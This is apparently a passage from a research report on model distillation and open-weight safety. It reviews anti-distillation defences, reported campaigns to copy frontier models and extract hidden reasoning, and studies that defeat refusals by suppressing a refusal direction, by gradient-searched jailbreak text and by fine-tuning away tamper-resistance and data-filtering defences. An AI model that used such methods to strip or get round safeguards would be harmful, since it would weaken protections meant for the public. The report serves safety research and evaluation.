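### Making outputs harder to learn from

Closed developers can also try to make their models' outputs less useful as training data. If an easy change to the outputs could make them useless for training a student model without inconveniencing customers, a developer could give everyone access and still prevent distillation. Researchers have tested several such changes, and the results are mostly discouraging for developers.

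*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) makes the broadest comparison, testing nine versions of three defences: paraphrasing the teacher's responses, inserting wrong answers, and withholding part of each response. The student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on 10,000 responses from the teacher, Qwen3-14B, to mathematics, programming and general requests. Across three benchmarks, only one of the 27 results showed a large effect. Removing the reasoning from the teacher's responses cut the student's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 67.8% to 31.4%. The same defence did not harm the student's programming, perhaps because a finished program already contains the steps of the solution.

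| Defence and test | Student's score | Effect on the teacher's service |
|---|---|---|
| Removing reasoning (Jiang, MATH-500) | 67.8% → 31.4% | Its own score fell from 78.4% to 12.6% |
| Making 30% of answers wrong (Jiang, MATH-500) | 67.8% → 66.6% | Its own score fell by almost a quarter |
| Heaviest paraphrasing (Jiang, MATH-500) | 67.8% → 69.4% | Its programming score fell by about 12% |
| Trace rewriting (Ma and colleagues, GSM8K) | 57.7% → 8.6% | Its own score rose from 88.8% to 91.6% |
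| Antidistillation sampling (Allouah and colleagues, GSM8K) | 57% → 34%, or 52% for a student that adapts | Its own score fell from 87% to 82%, and responses took 2.9 times as long |
| Changes of style (Ngo and Chattopadhyay, GSM8K and MATH500) | About 6–12% lower | None for users whom the developer does not suspect |

Deliberately inserting wrong answers had the worst trade-off. Making 30% of the teacher's answers wrong harmed paying customers far more than the student model, whose math performance barely changed.

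Trace rewriting looks much better in the table, but on GSM8K it mostly deleted the reasoning. Ma and colleagues had a second model rewrite each response so that it would teach a student poorly but still make sense and keep the right answer. The rewriting model also corrected some of the teacher's mistakes, which is why the teacher's score rose. When Allouah and colleagues examined the public GSM8K rewrites, they found that the median length had fallen from 240 words to 2, and that nearly 72% of the rewrites had five words or fewer. The student's 8.6% is accordingly close to the 3.43% that the same model reached from answers alone.

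Antidistillation sampling leaves the reasoning in place but changes the teacher's choice of words. At each step it favours tokens expected to harm a student, and the developer estimates that harm with a small stand-in model. It worked well against a student that trained on every trace equally, but a student that gave more weight to the more useful traces recovered most of the loss without extra queries to the teacher. The defence also visibly damaged some responses, including one that repeated the word "raiding" line after line. Allouah and colleagues devised a defence that needed less computation and produced more readable traces, but it too lost much of its effect against the student that favoured useful traces, whose score rose from 39% to 49%.

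Libon and colleagues independently studied antidistillation sampling and found that its measured effect depended on what they allowed the attacker to do. The student model lost about 40% of its accuracy under one set of assumptions, but only a few per cent under another. A developer that tests its defence only against a careless attacker may therefore wrongly believe it is protected.

Ngo and Chattopadhyay propose changing the style of responses only for users whom the developer suspects of distillation. The altered responses wander off the subject, pursue dead ends or use heavy jargon before reaching an answer. Student models learned somewhat less from them, and the strongest student lost the least. A capable model could undo the effect by rewriting the responses in plain language. The defence worked well only when at least three quarters of the student's training responses had been altered,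 so the developer would have to identify most of the copier's requests. It would also have to avoid flagging honest customers, who would get worse explanations without knowing why. The study did not measure how often honest customers would be flagged by mistake.

A developer may have more success detecting copies than preventing them. Ma and colleagues also hid an association between a trigger and a response in 10% of the traces. With five test questions, they could identify a distilled Llama-3.1-8B every time, with no false alarms. They detected a smaller student 55% of the time with five questions and 99% with twenty. Such a watermark doesn't prevent distillation, but it could give the developer evidence of it afterwards.

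### What hiding reasoning costs users

Of these changes, only withholding the trace reliably made a large difference. OpenAI and Anthropic already do this by showing customers only summaries. Summaries reveal less than complete traces, but Allouah and colleagues found that student models still learned a fair amount from them.

In Jiang's experiment, the teacher's own score on MATH-500 fell from 78.4% to 12.6% under the defence. A drop that large would be ruinous for users, but the figure is doubtful because the defence removed reasoning from responses the teacher had already finished, which should leave correct answers correct. The size of the drop suggests that the defence often removed or garbled the answers too. If so, the student also trained on many damaged answers, and the experiment overstates both how well the defence protects the teacher and how much it harms users.

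Commercial reasoning models avoid this loss of accuracy because they reason in full and then present a separate answer, but their users cannot check how the model reached that answer. An engineer cannot see which assumption led to a faulty design, and a pupil who wanted to learn the method may get only an outline. A summary can help, but the user cannot tell whether it leaves out the step that went wrong. This matters least for work that users can check directly, such as a program with good tests. Programming is also where removing the reasoning did not protect Jiang's teacher.

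### The missing measurement at the frontier

The student models in these experiments had between about 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, and most had 8 billion or fewer. The tasks were mainly mathematics problems with short, checkable answers, such as those in the GSM8K benchmark. A company building a rival to Fable 5.2 needs a model that can work for hours on a large program or a research question, and nobody can infer from GSM8K results how much a stronger teacher would help with that.

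The bias could go in either direction. Large students can absorb more from a teacher, and a trace of a long programming task may contain skills that would take a great deal of trial and error to discover. But a large student also has less to learn. The 3-billion-parameter Llama was almost unable to answer the questions at first, whereas the best open-weight models are only months behind their potential teachers and have already had extensive reinforcement learning.

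Most of the experiments also compare a teacher's traces with answers alone or with altered traces. The dispute over access depends on a different comparison, between a frontier teacher and the best teacher that a developer could use without permission. To make that comparison, researchers would have to train three copies of one large base model: one on a frontier model's outputs, one on an open-weight model's outputs, and one on neither. All three would then need the same reinforcement learning, because enough of it might erase an early advantage from good examples. Only a handful of companies could afford this experiment, and they have commercial reasons not to publish the results.

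## Reported copying of frontier models, and what developers say it contributes

Without that experiment, the main evidence about copying at the frontier comes from accusations and from people who build models. During 2026, American developers and the US government accused most of China's leading AI companies, which make many of the best open-weight models, of distilling American models without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic had barred these companies as customers.

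### The accusations

The first complaints of the year came in February. According to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*, Google said that a single campaign had sent Gemini over 100,000 requests, and OpenAI told Congress that DeepSeek was using disguised methods to copy American models. On February 23, Anthropic, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), accused three companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges (each a request and the model's reply) with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

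The White House made the same general charge in an April memo, ASIS International reported. In June, Anthropic wrote to US lawmakers about Alibaba. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) gives the letter's figures as 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5.

In September the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and said the Chinese government probably knew about it.

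Anthropic published much larger numbers on September 10 in its *Threat intelligence report September 2026*. It accused seven companies and gave volumes for five. The daily averages below assume that each campaign ran for the whole stated period.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
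| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

These add up to about 190 million exchanges, more than eleven times the February total, and Alibaba accounts for four fifths of them. Some of the increase may come from better detection. Of the other two companies, Anthropic says that SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and that MiniMax secretly ran a service reselling access to American models, apparently to collect its customers' exchanges.

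On September 30 OpenAI reported a coordinated campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the earliest activity to the first week of July. OpenAI attributed part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) noted that the company offered no hard evidence for this.

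Anthropic gives more detail about how it identified the companies responsible. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. Outsiders still cannot verify this. Anthropic also competes with these companies and cites the campaigns as a reason for strict chip export controls.

One sign of copying that anyone can check is that some Chinese models identify themselves as Claude. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, attributes this to fine-tuning on Claude's outputs. A model could also learn to do this from web pages that quote Claude. But several companies and three agencies have given similar accounts of copying, so Chinese developers have likely copied American models on a large scale.

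### The replies

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the agencies' advisory on September 9. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* quotes the ministry as saying that the accusations lacked factual and legal grounds and that distillation is a common, neutral technique. American developers agree that distillation is common but object to false accounts and to competitors using their outputs, which the ministry's second point doesn't address.

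*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) covered the June letter in the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment by the time of publication. The article quoted Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, who accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic accused SenseTime itself eleven weeks later.

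DeepSeek had already said in its R1 paper that it did not deliberately train the base model on answers from OpenAI's models. The US agencies contradict this, saying DeepSeek ran an organised campaign from late 2024 to produce training data for R1 and V3. They also call its published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of that data.

However, the agencies' list of DeepSeek's teacher models includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, seven months after R1. The agencies may have had later versions of V3 in mind, but August is also after the mid-2025 end date they give for this copying. The mistake doesn't disprove the campaign, but it is a reason to check the dates they give in other cases.

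### What the volumes amount to

In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert converts Anthropic's February figures into tokens. Moonshot and MiniMax together made about 16.4 million exchanges, which would total 164 billion to 410 billion tokens at 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each. Lambert rounds this to 150–400 billion. The fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, which he helped to build, had 20 billion tokens. He thinks a set ten times that size would be quite reasonable, so the two companies had enough to improve their models noticeably.

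MiniMax's share alone would be 130–325 billion tokens, at least 30 times the roughly 4 billion that Epoch AI estimated are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1. The number of tokens per exchange is a guess, but even at 1,000 tokens each, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would come to 13 billion tokens, about three times Epoch AI's estimate.

So MiniMax was not short of data, but it is much harder to say how the data affected its models. On the same assumption, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to between 1.5 and 3.75 billion tokens, not far below Epoch's figure for distilling R1. Yet Lambert expected them to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model. He thought they probably came from a small team experimenting, and some of the requests were only for Claude to grade answers.

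Many of the exchanges in Anthropic's September report were not new lessons for a student model either. Most of Z.ai's traffic over ten days in June went to cleaning up outputs it had already collected. Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as if they were their own. In one ten-day period Moonshot did this almost 300,000 times. Anthropic says Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training, but the others helped it only to serve customers. (They may also have made Kimi look better to those customers than it was.)

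Alibaba's total raises the same doubt. At Lambert's guess of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, 151 million exchanges would come to 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, or between a tenth and a quarter of the data DeepSeek used to pretrain R1's base model. That would be far more than is usual for fine-tuning. Either the exchanges were much shorter than Lambert guessed, or Alibaba used a large part of them for something else.

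Training on good outputs does not always improve a model. Lambert notes that researchers have often seen a student model get worse after training on a particular teacher model, for reasons that are hard to predict. But a count of exchanges can also understate the benefit. Anthropic says Alibaba also used Claude to build its training infrastructure and to research model architectures. A few thousand exchanges of that kind might help more than millions of sample answers.

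The companies' behaviour suggests they valued the newest models. When Anthropic released one during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. But switching models takes little effort, and access was cheap. Uren reports that Chinese grey-market users pay as much as 70–90% less than Anthropic's official prices.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

The most specific accusation about a model's origins concerns Kimi K3. In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who wrote the April memo, said that Moonshot had built a platform for distilling American models and had copied Fable 5 to make K3, according to The News International's *US accuses China's Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic Fable* (2026). In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI also said that Moonshot had extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train K3.

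Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, denied the copying claim on July 21, saying that K3's improvement came from original architecture and that the model was not a copy of an existing one. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) reports that, according to Moonshot, the new design scales about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2's. That may be true, but it doesn't settle whether Moonshot copied, because a company can invent a better architecture and still fine-tune the model on a rival's answers.

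Another Moonshot employee, Randy Xia, mocked the accusation. According to 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, Xia said Fable came out on July 1 and K3 on July 15, so Moonshot must have set a world record by researching, distilling, training and releasing a frontier model in 15 days.

Xia's dates omit Anthropic's first release of Fable 5 on June 9. July 1 was the day the model returned after the export-control order. Moonshot launched K3 early on July 17, Beijing time, 38 days after the first release. Fable 5 was available for about 19 of those days, three in June and sixteen in July. Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights by July 27, so it may have had a few more days to adjust them.

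At the average rate in Anthropic's table, Moonshot could have made nearly five million exchanges in nineteen days, more than the million or so prompts that Lambert says a typical fine-tuning set contains. Using the data in that time would have been harder. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and pretraining a model of that size takes months, so Fable 5 could have affected only the final stages. Moonshot would have had to filter the answers, fine-tune the model and repeat at least some of its reinforcement learning while preparing a launch. Lambert concludes from the timing that Fable 5, as a teacher model, probably had no impact on K3, though it might help later models.

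Anthropic's report gives the agencies' claim little support. It says that the campaigns it attributed to particular companies targeted its Opus models, and that the vast majority of the customer requests Moonshot passed on in that ten-day period went to Opus. Of its accounts of individual campaigns, only the one on Z.ai mentions Fable. Anthropic had good reason to publicise the copying of its best model, so the omission counts against the claim, although the agencies may know things that Anthropic does not. Researchers interviewed for *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also complained that the accusers had not supplied evidence.

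The agencies and Lambert could both be right, since Moonshot could have gathered a lot of Fable data too late for it to contribute much to K3. Older Claude models are a more plausible source of training data. Anthropic had detected Moonshot's first 3.4 million exchanges by February, almost five months before K3's launch, so Moonshot had ample time to train on them. Even Dean Ball of OpenAI, who attacked K3's release, accepted that distillation could not account for its performance.

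Kimi K3.1 Pro is a better candidate for Fable's influence because Moonshot published it on November 4, four months after Fable 5 became available again. The timing makes it possible that the data went into the model, but nobody has shown that it did.

### The core of development, or the start of it

The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' AI development rather than a supplement to it. The inference is weak, because a company may collect a lot of model output simply because it is cheap. Anthropic says, more cautiously, that the Chinese companies' advances depend "in significant part" on what they extracted.

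Two people who train models for a living think the contribution is smaller. Lambert says that after the first fine-tuning on a frontier model's answers, the developer still has to generate more examples with its own model, keep the good ones, and do extensive reinforcement learning before the model gets close to K3. He thinks copied data helps most when a developer enters a field where it is far behind. His example is CritPt, a physics benchmark that US laboratories lead by a wide margin.

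Beren Millidge, who works at the AI company Zyphra, also sees copied data as a "cold start", with the large gains coming afterwards from reinforcement learning. A developer with no model to copy from can have its own model try each problem many times and then train it on the best attempts. This takes more compute, but Millidge says it works perfectly well.

He also argues that Chinese companies could use human experts instead of frontier models. American laboratories pay firms such as Scale, Surge and Mercor to hire experts who solve problems and write down their reasoning, and China has plenty of experts too. He thinks Chinese companies prefer to copy models because it is much cheaper and less trouble, so losing access would not set them back massively. Millidge says Zyphra distils other companies' models for the same reason, so he has first-hand knowledge of what the practice achieves but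 also an interest in defending it.

This account is weakest in assuming that frontier models help only at the start. Millidge says the real difficulties in reinforcement learning are practical ones, such as building varied practice tasks that a model cannot cheat on, and that developers have to solve these themselves. But Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude to help develop such practice environments, and that Z.ai used it to write tasks, solutions and tests. If so, access to a frontier model saved them work in the later stages too. Comparing a student model's scores before and after training on copied answers wouldn't measure that saving.

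Anthropic adds that in its own research, distillation significantly improved programming, reasoning and tool use, with fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies collected. This is relevant evidence from a laboratory that can run large experiments. But a gain over a model trained without a teacher is weak evidence of how much better a teacher Claude is than an open-weight model, or of how much of the gain would remain after months of reinforcement learning.

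Copying can also partly make up for a shortage of chips. Producing millions of good training examples takes a lot of computing. Ai2 needed millions of processor-hours to make synthetic data for Olmo 3, many of them on a government supercomputer and donated cloud services. A company that gets its examples from Claude is in effect using Anthropic's chips. Lambert points out that getting into a banned service is far easier than smuggling in tens of thousands of processors. Cutting off access would therefore probably hurt most where chips are scarcest.

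Even so, Lambert does not think distillation is crucial to these companies, and doubts that anyone could easily measure how many months it takes off the lag. "Core" is too strong a word for this data, because a developer could replace it with more compute and paid experts. But replacing it would take time and money, and Millidge's "not massively" is compatible with a delay of some months on the newest skills.

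### Which limits kept copiers out

The bans on Chinese customers failed to stop them, but vetting seems to have worked better. Anthropic says all the campaigns it found targeted publicly available models, and it saw no attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. It can report only the attempts it notices, but copiers have far fewer accounts to hide among when only a few hundred known organisations use a model.

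Safeguards on a public model had a more limited effect, because Z.ai could turn to comparable models. Before it released GLM-5.3, Z.ai tried to collect Fable 5's answers to cybersecurity problems. Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results, so Z.ai gave up and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, because its staff judged those models' safeguards weaker.

OpenAI has since made its hidden reasoning much harder to extract. In its own test, attempts to recover protected reasoning from earlier in a conversation succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026). OpenAI announced the new protection on November 20, so it is too early to look for an effect on open models. If the best open models fall further behind during 2027, this change will be one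 possible cause.

### Open models as teachers

A developer that loses access to closed models, or prefers to obey their terms, can learn from open ones. Thinking Machines did this lawfully with Kimi K2.5. Sequoia Capital notes that Thinking Machines had pretrained its own model, Inkling, independently.

Open teachers have the advantage of showing their full reasoning, and a developer can run them on its own hardware without worrying that the owner will close its account. Lambert suggests they may also be easier to learn from because developers can modify and experiment with them. The OpenThoughts experiments also found that the strongest model is not always the best teacher.

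A newer technique, on-policy distillation, gives open teachers a further advantage. The student attempts a problem itself, and the teacher rates each token by how likely the teacher would have been to choose it. This gives the student detailed feedback on its own mistakes, which ordinary copying does not provide. But the developer needs the teacher's probabilities, which closed services rarely reveal. Lambert says post-training increasingly relies on a version with several teachers. These can be open-weight models or specialised versions of the developer's own models.

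One objection is that open teachers may only pass on what they learned from closed models, as K2.5 may have done for Inkling. Critics call this "distillation washing". If they are right, the supply of good open teachers still depends partly on access to American models. Lambert thinks the objection is getting weaker as open models improve. Also, any skills that a model develops through its own reinforcement learning, as R1-Zero did, are not copied from a closed model.

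A developer behind Moonshot and Z.ai, such as Thinking Machines when it built Inkling, can use an open model instead of a closed one to teach its own model most of the skills it lacks. Moonshot has no better open model to learn from, so to gain a skill that only closed models have, such as the physics that CritPt tests, it must copy a closed model, pay experts or use trial and error. Stricter limits on closed models would therefore slow the leading open developers first. Other developers would slow later, as the open releases they learn from became weaker or less frequent.

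## What researchers learn about safeguards from open weights

Safety researchers study many of the same open models that developers use as teachers. An outsider can use a closed service to find out that an attack works. Having the weights also lets them investigate why, build a defence, and measure how much effort it takes to undo that defence.

### What the weights add

Suppose a model refuses to explain how a door lock works. The user of a closed service sees only the refusal, but someone who has the weights can do four more things:

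1. Read the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes each word, and look for a pattern that appears when it refuses and not when it answers.
2. Compute gradients, which show how a small change to any weight or input would change the output.
3. Retrain the model to answer questions about locks, and check whether it also stops refusing other requests.
4. Repeat the test on exactly the same model years later.

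Michaelov and colleagues describe a test of whether models can recognise prime numbers, in which the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shifted by as much as 60% between their March and June 2023 versions. Nobody can now repeat the GPT-3.5 half of that comparison, because neither version of GPT-3.5 is still available. Jailbreak research on closed services has the same problem, because an attack that works in March may fail in June for reasons outsiders can't see.

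Researchers with the weights can also see how close a model came to complying when it refused, because they can calculate the probability of any given reply. A hundred refusals in a row could come from a model with a 1% chance of complying or from one with a one-in-a-million chance, and the difference matters if an attacker can try thousands of times.

Large open models are expensive to run, but Michaelov and colleagues point to a publicly funded American facility and a European counterpart where researchers can examine the internals of widely used open models for free.

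### From open models to closed ones

In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that refusal in the open chat models they studied depended on a single "direction" in the activations, roughly a pattern that can be weaker or stronger. The models mostly stopped refusing when the researchers suppressed this direction, and refused even harmless requests when they strengthened it. This suggests that refusal training had taught the models to withhold knowledge without removing it.

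A year earlier, Andy Zou and colleagues had used the gradients of open models to search automatically for text that gets models to answer requests they would otherwise refuse. Some of the text also worked on commercial chatbots whose weights the researchers had never seen. One likely reason is that some of the open models were trained on ChatGPT's answers and so resembled it.

Both findings are now less directly useful for attacking a commercial service. An attacker who can only send inputs and read outputs cannot suppress a direction inside the model, and separate classifiers may still block text that defeats the model's refusals. Researchers who find a weakness in an open model therefore have a good hypothesis about closed models, but they still have to test it on those models.

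Defenders have also used the findings. Zou's search method has become a standard test for new safeguards, and a defence called ReFAT trains a model to keep refusing even when someone suppresses the refusal direction. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) included a ReFAT model in a large test of open-weight safeguards, and retraining still defeated the defence.

### Training a model to resist changes

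One family of defences works on a model's internal representations, meaning the patterns of activations that stand for particular subjects. In the best-known version, circuit breaking, the developer:

1. collects text about a dangerous subject and text about ordinary ones;
2. records the model's activations on both;
3. trains the model until its activations on the dangerous text no longer resemble the originals, while those on ordinary text stay the same.

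A request that leads the model towards the dangerous subject should then produce useless text, even if its wording gets past the model's refusals. Developers can add latent adversarial training, in which they disturb the model's activations to provoke harmful behaviour and train it to behave well anyway.

Tamper-resistant training prepares a model for attacks that alter its weights. In a method called TAR, the developer repeatedly simulates an attack by fine-tuning the model on harmful data, then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would be less effective. A second training goal is meant to preserve the model's ordinary abilities. The risk is that a real attacker will do something the developer did not simulate.

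Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models, five of which had published defences of these kinds, against nine tampering methods. For each pairing of model and method, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by no more than a tenth. They scored answers to harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1, according to how fully and convincingly the model complied.

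Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering. The undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. Larger size did not protect Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which reached 0.93 after fine-tuning on just 64 examples.

TAR did best among the published defences, lowering the worst score for Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.88 to 0.76. But the defended model's MMLU-Pro accuracy was about 18% before any attack, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Few developers would accept that loss for such a small gain in safety.

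Some defences work better against weak attacks. Hossain and colleagues also tried a short fine-tuning run in which only 2% of the data was harmful. With carefully chosen settings, a defence called Booster cut the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. But against full-strength fine-tuning, neither of the two defences they tuned this way kept any model's score below 0.82. Protection against weak attacks is still useful because people often damage safeguards by accident. After fine-tuning on harmless data, the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 0.35 on average, and one of the defences reduced that to 0.26.

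These scores measure whether a model complies convincingly, not whether its instructions would work. They still help correct inventors' claims about their own defences. According to a review that Hossain and colleagues cite, papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but the best defence outsiders have tested lasted several hundred.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

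A developer can instead try to prevent the model from learning the dangerous material at all. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this with biology that might help someone make a weapon. They filtered the training data in stages:

1. They had a language model list key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject.
2. A program searched every training document for the terms. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two of them, and these stayed in.
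3. The strong filter removed every document that the program flagged. The weak filter did the same for most of training, but in the final phase a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered data. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training. The models trained on filtered data knew much less about the dangerous subject, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

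The filtered models also substantially resisted learning the missing material when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on it for 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as earlier defences had withstood. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly disabled circuit breaking but did not bring back the filtered knowledge.

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions, and the filtered models did well on them when given passages containing the answers. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passages. This gap is serious because many models can now search the web.

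Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning is also less protection than it sounds. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such run costs about $50 in computing. O'Brien and colleagues agree that the computing is cheap but argue that the training material may be the main obstacle. The documents and test questions they used cost over $200,000 to create, and those were fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous material. An attacker might need rare expertise to assemble the dangerous material itself, although nobody has measured how much expertise that would take.

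How thoroughly developers filter training data seems to matter a great deal. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Anthropic removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, its model's lead over random guessing on a test of harmful knowledge shrank by a third. OpenAI only roughly halved the amount of some biology data when it trained its open-weight model gpt-oss. That model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data OpenAI had not cut in this way.

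Filtering also appears to work better on knowledge than on attitudes. O'Brien and colleagues found that models other researchers had trained without toxic text were not consistently harder to retrain for harm. They suggest that filtering can remove specialised scientific facts because these come from a small number of documents, whereas a willingness to be rude or to comply with a bad request does not depend on precise knowledge.

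### The protein-model study

In October 2026 the UK's AISI published the most detailed test so far of filtering training data for biological models. Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as chatbots learn from text. Scientists use them for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually publish the weights, and some have left viral data out of training to make misuse harder.

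Maiwald and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, using the design of ESM-2, a popular protein model. They trained some on the full database and others on versions that excluded some or all viral proteins. The smallest exclusion covered only proteins from viruses that infect humans (0.11% of entries), and the largest covered all viral proteins and their close relatives (4.8%). Every model trained for the same number of steps, on about 315 billion tokens.

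Filtering mainly reduced the models' abilities on viral proteins. The researchers measured how well each model's ranking of mutation effects agreed with laboratory results, using a correlation in which 1 means perfect agreement. From the smallest unfiltered model to the largest, the correlation rose by 0.196 for viral proteins and 0.232 for others. For models trained without any viral proteins, it rose by 0.071 for viral proteins and 0.231 for others. The filtered models therefore got nearly all the benefit of greater size on ordinary proteins, but only about a third of it on viral ones.

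The effect of filtering varied a lot around the average, depending on the virus. In the largest filtered model, retroviruses accounted for about 78% of the loss in predicting hidden parts of viral proteins, among virus families with enough sequences to measure. For some other families, filtering hardly changed the predictions about mutations.

Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the removed proteins and measured how much computing it took to match the unfiltered models. The table gives the results for the broadest filter, with models tested on predicting hidden parts of viral proteins. An exaFLOP is a billion billion calculations, and the costs assume $4 per hour for an Nvidia H100 chip.

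| Parameters | Computing needed to recover | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 35 million | Under 0.04 exaFLOPs | Under $1 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 exaFLOPs | $1 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 exaFLOPs | $14–15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 exaFLOPs | $47–79 |

Even the largest model needed no more than about 1.3 billion tokens of fine-tuning, or 0.4% of what it had seen in pretraining. The amount needed rises with model size and could become an obstacle for much bigger models, but it rises too unevenly across the few sizes tested to predict at what size that would happen. Fine-tuning also made the models slightly worse on non-viral proteins, though this loss was far smaller than the gain on viral ones.

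AISI describes filtering as "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) had already found that fine-tuning could quickly restore filtered knowledge in some cases. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that filtering slows or deters people but does not stop them, and warns that language models can now help them remove such safeguards. A low compute requirement becomes more worrying if people no longer need to know much about training models.

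The study's limits could make filtering look either less or more effective than it is. The researchers trained each model only once, stopped much earlier than in the original ESM-2 training, and think longer training would have made filtering more effective. They also measured what the models could predict rather than their ability to cause harm. On the other hand, they tested only one way of restoring the lost abilities, and others may require fewer resources.

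Most of the protein data is public, so the attacker in this study did not face the data shortage that O'Brien and colleagues hope for. But one result supports their emphasis on data. When Maiwald and colleagues removed data on only some families of viruses, the models got worse mainly on those families and could not make up the loss from data on the other families. Restricting access to data on the most dangerous viruses might therefore keep models weak on them. The experiment in which coding agents rebuilt biological tools led to a similar recommendation, because the agents had needed suitable data.

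Maiwald and colleagues also describe an alternative in which the developer confines dangerous knowledge to a small part of the model during training. The developer can then delete that part before publishing the weights and keep the complete model for trusted users. This would suit a company that wants to serve vetted scientists and also release an open model. However, the published version might be just as vulnerable to retraining.

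### Testing what an attacker could do before release

These experiments explain why testing how well a model resists jailbreaks teaches a developer little about the risk of an open release. EleutherAI's blog post *Deep Ignorance* argues that refusal training and input filters can plausibly work only when people use a model through a service its developer monitors. Tse and colleagues point out that someone who retrains a downloaded model to stop refusing can also share the altered copy, so one successful modification may be enough for everyone. If the developer later improves the safeguards, the improvements reach only the people who choose to install the new version.

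Even so, developers' reports on recent open-weight releases, such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, have estimated possible harms from how often the published version refused unsafe requests, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). Wallace and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, instead wanted to know what gpt-oss could do after a determined attacker had modified it.

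They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of over a million dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They first used reinforcement learning to reward the larger gpt-oss model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it could still answer difficult science questions. They then trained it further to be as capable as possible in biology, using specialist data and practice with a web browser, and in cybersecurity, using hacking puzzles.

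The retrained model did worse overall than o3, then one of OpenAI's leading closed models. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. In separate tests with SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek-R1 with a browser.

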